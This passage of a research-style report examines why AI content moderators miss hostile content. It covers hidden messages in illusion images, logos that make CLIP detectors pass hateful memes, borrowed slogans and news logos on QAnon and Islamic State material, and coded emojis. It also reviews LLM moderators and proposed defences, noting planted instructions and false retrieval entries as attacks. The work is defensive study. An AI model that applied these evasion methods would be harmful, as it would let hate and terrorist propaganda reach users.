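The models did little better on the images that people had understood at once. GPT-4o caught about 5% of the hidden words and 4% of the hidden symbols in that group. Step-by-step instructions helped one open model, LLaVA-Next, reach 10.2% for words and 9.0% for symbols, the best result for any vision-language model. The same instructions made most of the other models worse.

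GPT-4o flagged all 62 messages when it could see them, so neither ignorance of the symbols nor bias in their favour explains its misses. A control experiment with 260 illusions that hid digits, to which no such bias would apply, confirms this. When Qu and colleagues asked what was hidden, the best model identified fewer than 10% of the digits. The failure occurs before the model judges whether the content is harmful, which distinguishes it from all four causes of a gap described at the start.

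Qu and colleagues traced the problem to the model's image encoder. When they plotted CLIP's representations of the illusions, images with the same scene clustered together, whatever message they contained. Web captions describe the obvious subject of a picture, so CLIP learned to represent the scene and ignore larger shapes running through it. *SMSP* (2026) offers a compatible explanation, that fine background detail draws the model's attention away from the hidden pattern. It also finds that multimodal models remain highly vulnerable.

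Removing detail makes the hidden content much easier for models to detect. Blurring the images and then increasing their contrast raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 3% to 70% and Q16's from 21% to 82%. *SemVink* (2025) found a similar effect with other kinds of hidden words and objects. Vision-language models recognised at most about 5% of them at full size, but between 91% and 100% after the researchers shrank the images. A platform could have its moderator judge a blurred or shrunken copy alongside the original, but it would first need to check how often the moderator flags harmless pictures after the same treatment.

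The team also trained a classifier on about 3,000 illusions, half of them harmless. It caught 95% of the hateful ones in the test set and wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless ones. However, each message appeared in up to 30 images, so most of the test messages were probably also in the training data, and a new symbol would be a harder test.

### Logos and the symbols of a cause

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether adding flags, awareness ribbons, charity marks or other cause symbols to hostile images makes a moderator more lenient. The evidence from altered memes and illusions shows that moderators read images poorly, but not that they favour any cause.

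In the closest experiment, *SLANT* (2024), Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues searched a bank of about 87,000 ordinary logos for those that most often made CLIP-based detectors classify a hateful meme as harmless. With several of these logos added, two of the three detectors caught almost none of the hateful memes. Randomly chosen logos had little effect.

Qraitem and colleagues found no clear connection between the effective logos and harmlessness. If the detectors had been responding to what the logos stood for, those of charities or peace movements should have worked especially well. The logos seem to lower the score because of accidental patterns in the training data, as some words do in text. Software that finds and covers logos recovered more of the lost accuracy than cropping the image did, because cropping often removed the words that made the meme hateful.

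Among 87,000 logos, some will lower a detector's score whatever they mean, so a researcher who tested one famous ribbon and found that it lowered the score couldn't attribute the effect to the cause the ribbon represents.

### An experiment with three symbols

A better test would use hostile images about a group unconnected with the causes involved. Researchers would make three copies of each image, adding a symbol of a cause the moderator favours to the first, a symbol of a cause it disfavours to the second and a neutral symbol to the third. The symbols would be the same size, in the same position and similar in colour and detail. The moderator would judge the three copies and the unaltered image. Researchers could identify the causes it favours beforehand by asking it to rate them in a separate task.

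Suppose the results for 500 hostile images were:

| Added symbol | Hostile images missed |
|---|---|
| None | 100 (20%) |
| Neutral | 130 (26%) |
| Disfavoured cause | 125 (25%) |
| Favoured cause | 190 (38%) |

The neutral symbol raises the miss rate by 6 percentage points, which is the effect of adding any graphic. The favoured symbol raises it by a further 12 points, which is the effect of favour. Because the moderator judges the same images each time, the researchers can count how many verdicts change. If the favoured symbol caused 80 new misses and corrected 20 old ones, the margin of error would be about four points, so chance would not explain the gap.

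The researchers would need many symbols of each kind, so that one logo with an accidental effect couldn't decide the result. They would also need harmless images with the same symbols, to tell whether a symbol raises the moderator's threshold for flagging any image or makes it worse at telling hostile images from harmless ones. They would also have to ask the moderator to name each symbol, since it can't favour a cause whose emblem it doesn't recognise.

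As in any counterfactual test, people would have to check that the versions are equally harmful. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) points out, for example, that a national symbol isn't hateful by itself but may suggest exclusion in some scenes.

Even a clear result could arise because familiar emblems usually appear in harmless pictures. To rule this out, researchers could invent an emblem and tell the moderator that it belongs to a favoured cause in half of the trials and to a disfavoured one in the other half. The images would be identical, so only the stated meaning could change the verdict. Researchers could then repeat the test with opposing political personas, which others have so far tried only on unaltered memes, to see whether the effect reverses with the moderator's assigned politics. The results might not apply to emojis in real posts, which reach the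 model as text.

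## Campaigns that borrowed a trusted cause or an innocent symbol

Outside the laboratory, users have put trusted slogans and familiar logos on content that platforms wanted to remove. The people who document these campaigns mostly see what stayed online. They seldom know whether software examined a post, and they can't tell whether the platform would have removed the same post without the slogan or logo. The cases are therefore better evidence of which slogans and logos users borrowed than of why moderation failed.

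A slogan or news logo helps a hostile user if the moderator recognises it and either approves of it or exempts it, whereas a code word helps only if the moderator doesn't recognise it. Teaching a moderator what a code word means can defeat the code, but teaching it the name of a famous charity wouldn't help, because it already knows the name.

### QAnon and a children's charity

QAnon is a conspiracy theory that grew out of anonymous messages on the forum 4chan. Its followers believe that a secret group of child abusers runs the world. In the summer of 2020, as platforms began to restrict them, they adopted the slogan "Save the Children", which is also the name of a charity founded in 1919. *Paved with Bad Intentions* (Buntain, Johns and colleagues, 2022) reports that the hashtag had attracted little attention before then. The charity's account used it in 16 tweets between 2011 and 2019,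 averaging 37 retweets each. In early August 2020, weekly engagement with Facebook posts containing the hashtag rose to about 60 times its level over the previous year.

If ordinary use of the hashtag continued as before, about 59 of every 60 interactions came from the new wave. Funke (2020), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, traced that wave to Facebook groups and Instagram profiles devoted to QAnon and the older Pizzagate conspiracy theory. It then spread into parenting groups, so many people who shared the hashtag probably didn't know where the wave had started. By the end of the summer, researchers had identified more than 100 Facebook groups that mixed campaigning against child trafficking with QAnon material, and the groups' membership had grown thirtyfold.

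The followers presented their campaign as child protection, which almost everyone supports, so anyone who objected could look indifferent to child abuse. They also used photographs of children in distress, like those familiar from charity appeals. Buntain and colleagues found that these pictures showed far more white children and children under 13 than trafficking statistics would predict. That pattern appears across a large collection of posts, so a moderator judging one post at a time couldn't use it.

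Facebook's first known response was to block the slogan. Truth or Fiction, a fact-checking site, reported that users noticed on August 5 that the hashtag had stopped working. Boing Boing's *QAnon disinformation cult is behind #SaveTheChildren and #SaveOurchildren rallies* (2020) quotes an NBC News report that Facebook's notice cited its community standards and that the brief block inflamed the campaign. Later that month, Facebook began to restrict groups that advocated violence through "veiled language and symbols particular to the movement", Good Morning America reported.

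The broader ban, in October, covered QAnon groups, pages and Instagram accounts but still allowed individual posts and personal Facebook accounts (Fortune, 2020). Facebook also said that a specialist team would look for banned material instead of relying on user reports. For the hashtag itself, it chose the milder measure of adding "credible" information, according to *Facebook will fight QAnon by adding 'credible' info to #savethechildren hashtag* (Robertson, 2020). Ten months after the ban, Snopes' *QAnon Still Thrives on Facebook Nearly a Year After 'Ban'* (2021) described a QAnon group that was about a month old, with a huge "Save The Children" banner and nearly 800 posts.

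Few of these posts are known failures of AI moderation. Facebook had no general ban on QAnon groups until October, and even after that an individual post could have been within the rules. The group that Snopes found is a clearer failure because the ban covered it, but nobody has established whether Facebook's software examined the group and passed it. The August block is also evidence that Facebook's systems did not treat the slogan as harmless.

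A classifier trained before July 2020 would have seen the hashtag mostly in charity appeals, and could also have learned to treat it as a sign of a harmless post. That association would have been out of date within weeks. No published test shows that any classifier learned it, and the approval known to have helped the campaign came from people. In a survey of QAnon followers on Telegram, the most common reason they gave for being attracted to the movement was the wish to save children.

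The campaign harmed the organisations whose cause it had borrowed. Some followers accused Save the Children of trafficking children, and the charity received hundreds of threatening calls and voice messages. Sentinel Colorado reported that the charity repeatedly denied any connection with the campaign. Polaris, which runs the main American trafficking hotline, estimated that it could have worked on 42 more trafficking cases with the effort it spent on false reports in 2020. It also told Business Insider that unfounded accusations about child trafficking can do more harm than good. Buntain and colleagues report that several child-protection organisations received more donations, but that the campaign undermined fundraising elsewhere.

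### News logos on Islamic State videos

Supporters of the terrorist group Islamic State borrowed from the news media instead. A broadcaster's logo could in principle lead a moderator to apply the exemption for news reporting.

Ayad (2020), in *The Propaganda Pipeline*, followed a network of these supporters on Facebook for 87 days. The study was for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London organisation that researches extremism. It identified 288 accounts, 90 of them controlled by one user. By late May, the core network had shared 50 videos, which drew more than 34,000 views.

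Some of the supporters placed the branding of France 24, the BBC or Russia Today over official Islamic State videos. One 50-minute video opened with genuine France 24 footage and kept the channel's logo in the corner throughout. It had 1,400 views and 282 shares by mid-May. Other videos included the BBC News theme music, according to MyJoyOnline.

Facebook checks uploads against a list of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of known terrorist material. Ayad suggests that these videos got through because the system failed to recognise copies that supporters had lightly edited, which is a simpler explanation than an AI moderator mistaking them for journalism. Hash matching doesn't interpret a video, so a broadcaster's logo would help only by altering the picture.

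Many accounts in the same network covered the Islamic State emblem with a cartoon sun, a coloured dot or a portrait of a child, none of which suggests journalism. Ayad found that disguised videos generally stayed online longer than undisguised ones, but didn't compare news logos with the other coverings. If a sun worked as well as the France 24 logo, the news exemption didn't help keep the videos online.

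Two other findings point to gaps in detection. An hour-long programme from Islamic State's radio station stayed up with the station's logo visible. Supporters had turned the audio into a new video, so Facebook probably had no hash for it. Supporters posting in Indonesian, Somali, Albanian and other languages often shared official videos without disguising them, and Ayad had the impression that Facebook moderated their accounts less heavily than Arabic ones.

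A written caption is the stronger candidate for a borrowed exemption. One supporter captioned a violent Islamic State video as the work of terrorists, using a name for the group that its opponents prefer. The video was still online more than two weeks later and had more than 16,300 views. Ayad thinks the caption probably protected it. A moderator could have read the caption as condemnation, or a classifier could have associated its wording with news reports. Only the first would be a misapplied exemption, and we can't tell from this case which happened. The user had been posting Islamic State material all month, so a moderator that considered the account's history would have had good reason to doubt the caption.

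Facebook's reply to the study contains one of the few figures that resemble a miss rate. According to the reply, Facebook's ordinary counter-terrorism procedures had removed 250 of the 288 accounts and missed 30, or about 10%. The reply doesn't explain what happened to the other eight. The miss rate covers accounts rather than posts, doesn't separate software from human reviewers and doesn't compare disguised with undisguised material. It also includes only accounts that Ayad could find by following one network's connections.

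Facebook had reported that it found 99% of terrorist content before any user complained. That figure is consistent with the 10% because it is a share of the content Facebook removed, which excludes videos that nobody detected or reported.

Islamic State supporters have since gone further and invented their own news outlets. ISD's *IS Alternative News Network Press Release* (2022) counts 38 of them across five platforms, with 108,268 followers in total. Their videos received more than a million views on Facebook in a year. An invented outlet has no reputation to borrow, so it can imitate only the look of journalism. Other supporters ran entire channels under the names of real broadcasters, including Al Jazeera. ISD describes this as a new step beyond putting a famous logo on a single video.

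More recent evidence suggests that hiding the group's emblem matters at least as much as adding a trusted one. A later study by Ayad, reported by 404 Media, found 350 Islamic State accounts on Facebook. One video with the group's branding blurred had more than 77,000 views.

### Patriotic language in Chinese protests

The Chinese internet users who borrowed official language in 2022 were protesting against their government, and their posts were not hateful. Their case is relevant because the censors had clear preferences, including patriotism and praise for the authorities. People can use any moderator's favoured language as cover, whether or not they mean harm.

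Shanghai's 25 million people went into lockdown starting on March 28, 2022. Users of Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X, began posting the first line of the national anthem, which calls on people who refuse to be slaves to rise up. The line trended over a weekend until censors removed posts and search results that contained it, according to VOA. Censors had also blocked the line in early 2020, when users of another platform posted it in anger at the authorities' silencing of Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned about the coronavirus.

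In mid-April, protesters used a hashtag that the state itself was promoting. The state broadcaster CCTV had started it to condemn the United States' human rights record, and Weibo had artificially ranked it second among its trending topics. Freedom House's *China’s Censors Aim to Contain Dissent During Harsh COVID-19 Lockdowns* (2022) describes how users filled it with tens of thousands of complaints about rights in China. Censors had begun deleting the posts by 4 a.m. The protesters then moved to other anti-American hashtags from state media, according to Koetse's *How Chinese State Media’s ‘America is Bad’ Hashtags Are Backfiring on Weibo*.

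An official hashtag gave the protesters an audience as well as cover. CCTV's hashtag had more than 580 million views by April 15. Censors could hardly block it without also silencing the state's own message, so they had to judge each post and remove only the complaints, which takes longer than blocking a phrase.

The third disguise was exaggerated praise. A deadly fire in Urumqi on November 24 set off protests across China, and many people blamed lockdown measures for trapping the victims. Soo reports in *Chinese users work to save protest content against massive censorship* (2022) that users posted long strings of words such as "good", "sure" and "right". ThePrint quotes a researcher who interprets the repetition as sarcasm about the ban on criticism. Kuwait Times reports that these posts spread after the authorities blocked more obvious keywords, and that censors deleted many of them within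 days.

A filter that adds up the weights of words, like the invented one described earlier, would rate such a post as extremely favourable to the government. It would miss the criticism, which lies in the repetition and timing rather than in the individual words. A more capable model could detect both, but if it had been trained to favour praise of the authorities, it might still allow the post because of this value-induced blind spot.

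No account of the protests shows that either failure occurred. Chinese platforms use both people and AI, and outsiders can't tell which let a post through. Han Rongbin, a political scientist who spoke to Soo, attributes the delay in November to the number of posts and the time censors need to study a new tactic. Fortune (2022) also reported that censors struggled with the volume of complaints during the Shanghai lockdown. Freedom House says some human censors may have been slow on purpose.

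The authorities eventually responded by restricting the favoured language itself, including the anthem, the phrase "happy birthday" and references to the film *La La Land*, whose title users had adopted to discuss sensitive subjects. Koetse reports that some fans of such films complained that they could no longer discuss them by title.

The companies had a strong incentive to accept that kind of damage. Angeli Datt, a Freedom House analyst, told VOA that the platforms, which face steep fines if they remove too little, do most of the censorship themselves. A moderator penalized only for what it misses will flag too much. Facebook's block on the charity's slogan had a similar effect on a smaller scale because it affected everyone who used the hashtag, whatever they meant by it.

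### Words and emojis with a second meaning

Coded language needs no approval from the moderator, and it works for as long as the moderator takes it at face value.

ISD's *Lexical laundering*, published in August 2026, follows antisemitic slang from 4chan to mainstream platforms. As the words spread, insiders still understand their hostile meaning, but the people using them can more easily deny it to everyone else. New terms appear faster than platforms can add them to blocklists, and many look harmless.

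A blocklist eventually stops being useful even if it includes the right word. Suppose a word appears in 1,000 posts on a fringe forum, and 900 of them are hostile. It then spreads to a large platform, where it appears in 50,000 posts, of which 1,000 are hostile. A moderator that flagged every use would be right 90% of the time on the forum but only 2% of the time on the platform. The moderator first has to learn the code, and once the word is popular, it also has to work out which meaning each writer intends.

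The surrounding conversation can help a moderator understand coded language. VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025) examines the comments under a Daily Mail TikTok clip of Elon Musk's speech at Donald Trump's inauguration. The clip had 70 million views and 131,000 comments within days. The researchers collected comments by hand and sorted them into four categories, including far-right coded language. They found emojis, numbers and symbols that referred to neo-Nazi ideas or stood for ethnic groups. Some users explained to newcomers how to use the codes correctly, so a moderator that read the whole thread could have learned them.

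The study can't show how often TikTok missed such comments. The researchers couldn't see comments that TikTok had already removed, and they chose the video because it had attracted so much attention. The surviving comments would look much the same whether TikTok had caught 10% of the coded ones or 90%.

Advocacy groups' reports have a similar limitation, because the groups choose which examples to publish. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, warns in *Coded Hate* (2025) that extremists use innocuous phrases, symbols and numbers to spread hate on mainstream platforms. Such examples show that people use a code, but they don't show what share of coded posts a platform catches, or whether that share is lower than for plainly worded attacks.

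CyberWell, an Israeli nonprofit that monitors antisemitism online, has documented coded words and emojis used against Jews in English and Arabic. CyberWell (2026) describes itself as a trusted partner of Meta, TikTok and YouTube. Its October 2026 comment to the Oversight Board cites an AI-generated Instagram video celebrating the Holocaust. The text on the video uses a juice box emoji to stand for Jews, because "juice" sounds like "Jews".

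The video shows Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, so a moderator could have been suspicious without knowing that code. If Instagram's software examined the video and passed it, failure to recognise the emoji can be only part of the reason. The example is better evidence that users combine codes with open references than that the code alone gets content past moderation.

### The Oversight Board's emoji cases

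The Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026) covers the best-documented failures involving coded language, because Meta had to explain what its systems did at each stage. It concerns two posts from May 2025 that used monkey emojis to refer to Black people. One was a Facebook video from Brazil that dubbed and captioned a film scene about who owns a monkey, so that it appeared to be about Spanish football clubs competing for young Brazilian players. The other was a comment on an Instagram video in which a user in Ireland condemned a racist incident. The commenter looked forward to more trouble on the streets.

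| Stage | Video from Brazil | Comment from Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| Automated detection | The classifier examined the post and found no violation | The classifier couldn't confidently identify the language as English and took no action |
| User reports | 12 people reported it | 62 people reported it |
| Response to the reports | Meta didn't prioritise it for human review | Meta didn't prioritise it for human review |
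| Appeal | Human review left it up | Human review left it up |
| After the Board chose the case | Meta removed it in July 2025 | Meta removed it in July 2025 |

These are confirmed misses by automated moderation, which makes them unusual among the campaigns and codes described here. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain them well. Meta's public rules explicitly forbid comparing Black people to apes, and its internal guidance lists the monkey emoji as a possible way of doing so. Meta also told the Board that it had trained its classifiers on examples of emojis in potentially hateful posts.

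The two classifier errors had different causes. To understand the Brazilian video, a moderator had to connect the film scene, the names of the clubs, the caption and the racist abuse of Black footballers. A model that can recognise what the emoji sometimes means could still miss that connection. In the Irish case, the classifier never assessed the emoji because it couldn't confidently identify the language. As with the hidden images in the previous section, the failure occurred before the moderator's values could affect the decision.

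The human reviewers did no better. Meta blamed ambiguous context, incomplete reviews and mistakes in applying its guidance to emojis. A technical fault had also sent the Brazilian video to a reviewer who couldn't read Portuguese.

Some misses of this kind result from Meta's choices. Its classifiers prioritise explicit violations to reduce wrongful removals, and coded attacks are not explicit. Since January 2025, Meta has also generally waited for a user report or a referral from a trusted partner before removing hateful posts that its software detects. Dozens of people reported these two posts, so this policy doesn't explain why they stayed up, but it would let a coded post stay up if only sympathetic users saw it.

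Meta can't solve the problem by banning the emoji. The Board looked at the 150 public Facebook and Instagram posts containing it that got the most engagement over a year, and most showed real monkeys, memes or harmless pranks. In discussions about Black people, some users used the emoji as an insult and others used it to comment on racism. Some who appeared to be Black applied it to themselves, although the Board couldn't verify who they were. As with reclaimed slurs, the right verdict may depend on who is speaking, which a moderator can't verify.

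Emojis appear in a substantial share of some kinds of abuse. The Board cites a study for the English footballers' union that found more than 3,000 explicitly abusive tweets to players in 2020. Of these, 56% were racist, and 29% of the racist tweets, or roughly 490, used emojis. These figures include only abuse the researchers recognised and don't show how much of it Twitter removed.

How a case reaches the Board also limits which errors it can reveal. Both of these cases began with users who objected that Meta had left a post up, so they could only have revealed misses. The Board's cases about reclaimed slurs could only have revealed over-flagging, so neither set can establish which error is more common.

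The Board recommended that Meta audit the data it uses to train its classifiers and regularly add new examples of hateful emojis in all languages. Meta replied in *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025, updated April 2026) that the data already include such examples and that it generally updates the data every day. If so, more examples alone may not prevent errors like the one in the Brazilian case. Meta expects more advanced AI to keep up better with code words and changing emoji meanings. The two cases don't show whether it will, because no language model reviewed either post.

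## Meta's language-model moderators and the defences proposed for them

Meta expects more advanced AI to handle coded posts better, and language models already do much of the work its human reviewers used to do. In March 2026, the company announced that it would introduce the new systems across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside firms. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the systems use large language models and that Accenture is among the firms that have supplied human moderators.

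### Early results and a faster timetable

Meta (2026) cited several results from early tests:

- The systems found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught.
- User reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%.
- The systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with an error rate more than 60% lower.
- Views of ads with scams and other serious violations fell by 7%.

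None of these results concerns hate speech or gives a miss rate. If reviewers had been catching 200 of every 1,000 violating posts, a system that caught twice as many would still miss 600. Scams also leave evidence that hate speech usually doesn't, such as a suspicious web address or a login from a new place.

Meta also expects the systems to cover the languages of 98% of people online and to adapt to new code words and emoji meanings, but it published no accuracy figures for either. It promised to deploy the systems only once they consistently outperform its current methods. People will still make the highest-risk decisions, such as those on appeals over disabled accounts.

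The Financial Times reported, citing four people with knowledge of the plans, that by June language models had replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review this year. The change could save Meta billions of dollars a year, according to a Chinese summary of that report, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) gives the target as more than 90% of the review workload for certain content formats by the end of the year. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, cites Axios for Meta's own statement that AI does half of its content review. The 90% in Hutchinson's title refers to review work on some kinds of content, not to staff.

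For those formats, human reviewers would see at most one in ten of the posts that used to reach them. Most posts that a classifier could not label confidently would go to a language model instead, which might be misled by the same cue.

Meta's published error rates can't show whether that is happening. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content produced in a quarter, which allows up to 100 million wrongful removals per 100 billion pieces. Because the figure is a share of all content, it doesn't show what share of removals are wrong. It also leaves out harmful content that moderators miss.

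Meta's closest published measure of what its moderation misses is prevalence, an estimate from labelled samples of how much violating content people see. Meta now plans to use AI for this measurement too. If the measuring model makes the same mistakes as the moderating model, it will label the missed posts acceptable and the estimate will be too low. The estimate already depends on who labels the samples. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, which Meta attributes to changes in reviewer training and workflow.

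### The Oversight Board's inquiry

On October 1, the Oversight Board asked for public comments on how companies should use language models for moderation. It raised concerns about the models' trouble with sarcasm, humour and coded language, their inherent biases, their hallucinations (invented facts), and whether they would protect human rights in a crisis. The Oversight Board (2024) had already warned that moderation algorithms could favour one side of an ideological divide.

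The Board also expects benefits, including fewer wrongful removals and human reviewers seeing less disturbing material. It has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system, so its report could contain better evidence than outside researchers can obtain, if Meta lets it publish the details.

### Judging a post with and without the cue

A platform can use the counterfactual test as a defence as well as a measurement. Software removes a known cue from a post, such as an affectionate phrase or a charity's hashtag, and the AI moderator classifies both versions. If the results differ, a person reviews the original. If they differ for 3% of 10,000 posts, 300 need review.

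Suppose all 10,000 posts carry the cue and 200 of them are hateful. With the miss rates from the first section's example, the moderator misses 80 of the hateful posts (40%) when it reads them with the cue and 32 (16%) when it reads them without it. If those 32 are among the 80, the test sends the other 48 to a reviewer. The other 252 of the 300 posts in the queue are harmless. A platform that removed all 300 without review would take down about five harmless posts for every hateful one, and the 32 that the moderator missed both times would stay online.

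The audits described earlier used counterfactual tests to measure moderators, not to choose posts for review, but they show that the method can find cues that affect moderators' decisions. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* also reports that placing a topic cue before harmless comments changed how often models wrongly flagged them. Asking the models why they had flagged a comment was less informative, because their answers were generic.

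Some verdicts change for reasons unrelated to the cue. *Safety-Flag* (2026) swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" in the answer options. On one benchmark, this raised Gemma-2-9B's miss rate from 6% to 46% and lowered its false-alarm rate from 26% to 4%. A platform should therefore keep the prompt fixed and run a control that removes an irrelevant phrase of similar length instead of the cue. If the control changes 2% of verdicts and removing the cue changes 3%, most of the review queue is probably noise.

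The method also assumes that the cue doesn't affect the right verdict, which is often false for counterspeech. A post may quote an insult and then condemn it. Once the software removes the condemnation, only the insult remains, and the two versions should get different verdicts. If a person reviews the original, the error only wastes the reviewer's time. But if a developer used preference training to make the moderator give both versions the same verdict, the moderator would learn to ignore the condemnation, and would have to either flag the counterspeech or allow the insult.

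A moderator can also give the same wrong verdict with and without the friendly phrase. If it doesn't recognise a code word, it will pass the post either way.

Each post needs at least two judgments, and every additional cue tested separately adds another. Hostile users would probably respond by choosing cues that the platform hasn't listed, or by wording sentences so that removing the cue changes the meaning. A longer list would catch some of these posts, but it would also send more harmless ones to reviewers.

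### Moderators that apply a supplied rule

A policy-following moderator is a model that receives a written rule with each post and judges whether the post breaks it. If the model follows the rule closely, its own biases should matter less. OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard, its model of this kind, for harms with too few examples to train a good classifier. Hostile posts disguised with a cue that users have only just borrowed would be one such harm.

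OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which the models applied several policies to each text at once. An answer counted as correct only if every label was right. The larger version scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 and 32.5% for the general model that the larger version was based on. These scores understate the models' accuracy on individual policies. For example, a model that applied five policies with 86% accuracy each, making independent errors, would get all five right only 47% of the time. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used, so the accuracy per policy is unknown.

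On OpenAI's public moderation dataset from 2022, both versions scored an F1 of 0.83, slightly above GPT-5's 0.80, but they scored slightly below GPT-5 on a collection of chatbot queries. OpenAI warns that the models' written reasoning can contain invented material, including rules that differ from the supplied policy. A reviewer therefore can't assume that the stated reasons follow the platform's rule.

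CoPE, a much smaller model from the company Zentropi, answers only yes or no. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) describe training it on contradictory examples, which they made by writing policies ranging from very permissive to very strict and labelling the same posts under each. A post that mocks a religion might break one policy and comply with another. A model that had only learned which posts usually count as hateful would be wrong under many of the policies, so CoPE had to use the policy it was given.

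To produce the labels, the team worded each policy in two ways and had a tool based on GPT-4 apply both. People reviewed the posts whose two labels differed, and the team revised the policy until both wordings gave nearly the same results.

The table compares CoPE with GPT-4o on policies and posts that were not in CoPE's training data. The error rates are calculated from the published recall and precision.

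| Test | CoPE: violations missed | CoPE: flags that were wrong | GPT-4o: violations missed | GPT-4o: flags that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, Zentropi's data | 7% | 11% | 22% | 3% |
| Hate speech, outside dataset | 12% | 20% | 22% | 9% |
| Toxicity | 13% | 7% | 11% | 36% |
| Harassment | 22% | 31% | 83% | 0% |

On both hate speech tests, CoPE missed fewer violations than GPT-4o, but a larger share of its flags were wrong. Both models had an F1 score of 0.84 on the outside dataset. CoPE did worst on harassment, which Chakrabarti and colleagues can't fully explain. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the comparison doesn't show how CoPE would fare against current models.

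Contradictory training should weaken the influence of both word statistics and value leanings, because no word or cause is safe under every policy. But Chakrabarti and colleagues tested CoPE only in English and didn't audit it for differences between demographic groups. They say it is an open question whether the method reduces bias. They also excluded rules that require a moderator to infer the author's intentions. Exemptions for reclaimed slurs and counterspeech often depend on intention, so CoPE's scores may not apply to the rules that hostile users are most likely to exploit.

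Following a vague rule closely can cause over-flagging. In *Would it stay up?*, Karg used CoPE to judge test statements under 29 versions of nine platforms' hate speech rules. Snapchat's short rule bans content that demeans people or promotes discrimination on grounds that include religion and immigration status. Under several versions of this rule, CoPE removed criticism of immigration policy that Karg had written as an example of permissible speech. Its confidence was as high as 79%. A more precise rule might fix this, but policy writers would have to anticipate the problem.

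In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested current general-purpose models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. They gave the models Bluesky's rules and compared the models' decisions with those of the platform's own moderation, which combines software and people. The table shows the results for 1,000 randomly chosen posts.

| Moderator | Harmful posts missed | Flags that were wrong |
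|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's live system | 88% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 | 33% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 | 33% | 58% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 38% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 | 42% | 69% |

Gemini's F1 score was 0.60, compared with 0.22 for the live system. But the random sample contained fewer than 30 harmful posts, so Gemini's miss rate could be off by nearly 20 percentage points either way. The harms also included pornography, gore and self-harm, so the result isn't specific to hate speech.

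Detailed enforcement rules roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Adding definitions to prompts for reclaimed slurs had less consistent effects. When Majumdar and colleagues asked two models to cite the rules behind their verdicts, each left about half of the 177 rules unused. This may be because few posts raised those issues, but the result doesn't show how the models would handle rarely used exemptions. Meta's policy is nearly nine times as long as Bluesky's.

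Past decisions worked almost as well as written rules, giving Gemini an F1 of 0.59 at about three times the cost. The guard model Llama Guard scored 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general model it came from, and adding the full policy didn't close the gap. Similarly, *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports that guard models for images often recognise risky content but don't reliably change their verdict when the rule changes.

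Users who know that a moderator follows its rules closely have an incentive to make hostile posts resemble whatever the rules exempt. Anyone can download gpt-oss-safeguard and CoPE, so these users can also study the models without the platform noticing. Keeping the enforcement details secret would make evasion harder, but it would also make the rules harder for ordinary users to follow.

A post might contain instructions addressed to the moderator. In chat tests of resistance to this kind of hijacking, the two versions of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 73% and 51%, lower than the models OpenAI built them from. OpenAI doesn't intend the safeguard versions for chat, so the figures may not apply to moderation.

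### Retrieving slang and community knowledge

Written rules are little help if the model can't interpret a word in the post. Retrieval addresses this by keeping explanations of such words in a searchable collection outside the model. When a post arrives, software finds the entries closest to it in meaning and adds them to the prompt. Staff can add a new code word the day they learn of it, without retraining the model.

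In *Mod-Guide*, Das, Alam and colleagues (2026) built such a collection with 22 members of two minorities in Bangladesh, Hindus and the Indigenous Chakma people. The participants supplied 132 examples of speech that they found insensitive and explained why. GPT-4 then wrote feedback on the examples, with and without retrieval.

In one example, a comment dismissed as ignorant those who want the army to leave the Chittagong Hill Tracts, where many Chakma live. GPT-4 without retrieval found nothing wrong with the comment. GPT-4 with retrieval called it potentially condescending, which a Chakma expert considered more accurate. In another example, neither version detected a vulgar insult to Indigenous women, written in Bengali slang with Latin letters.

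These results are encouraging but weak evidence that retrieval improves moderation. Two experts assessed the feedback on only ten posts. The posts came from the same collection that GPT-4 could search, so it could often find the post it was judging, along with an explanation of what was wrong. Insults that weren't in the collection would be harder to judge. Fifteen people, including three who had taken part in earlier stages of the study, also chose the feedback they found most useful. They were comparing moderator roles, such as teacher and judge, so their choices don't show whether retrieval helped.

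Participants considered all the examples insensitive, so the study couldn't measure over-flagging. The comment about the army is a political opinion as well as a slight. Advising its author to rephrase it is much milder than removing it, and a platform would need a narrower standard for removal.

The risk is greatest for common words with a hostile second meaning. In the earlier example, a code word appears in 50,000 posts, 1,000 of them hostile. Suppose an entry explaining the code raises the number of hostile posts caught from 100 to 800, but also raises wrong flags from 0.1% to 5% of the 49,000 harmless posts. The platform would catch 700 more hostile posts and wrongly flag about 2,400 more harmless ones. Entries should therefore also describe the word's ordinary meaning and the contexts in which each meaning is likely.

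Retrieval also can't correct a moderator that has learned the code but misreads the post, as may have happened with the Brazilian video in the Oversight Board's emoji cases.

Users can easily replace a code word once the platform has recorded it, although newcomers then have to learn the replacement. If anyone can submit entries, hostile users could also submit false ones, either to make a code word seem harmless or to make the moderator flag a minority's ordinary words. Having community members check submissions would reduce this risk but slow the updates.

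### Panels of models

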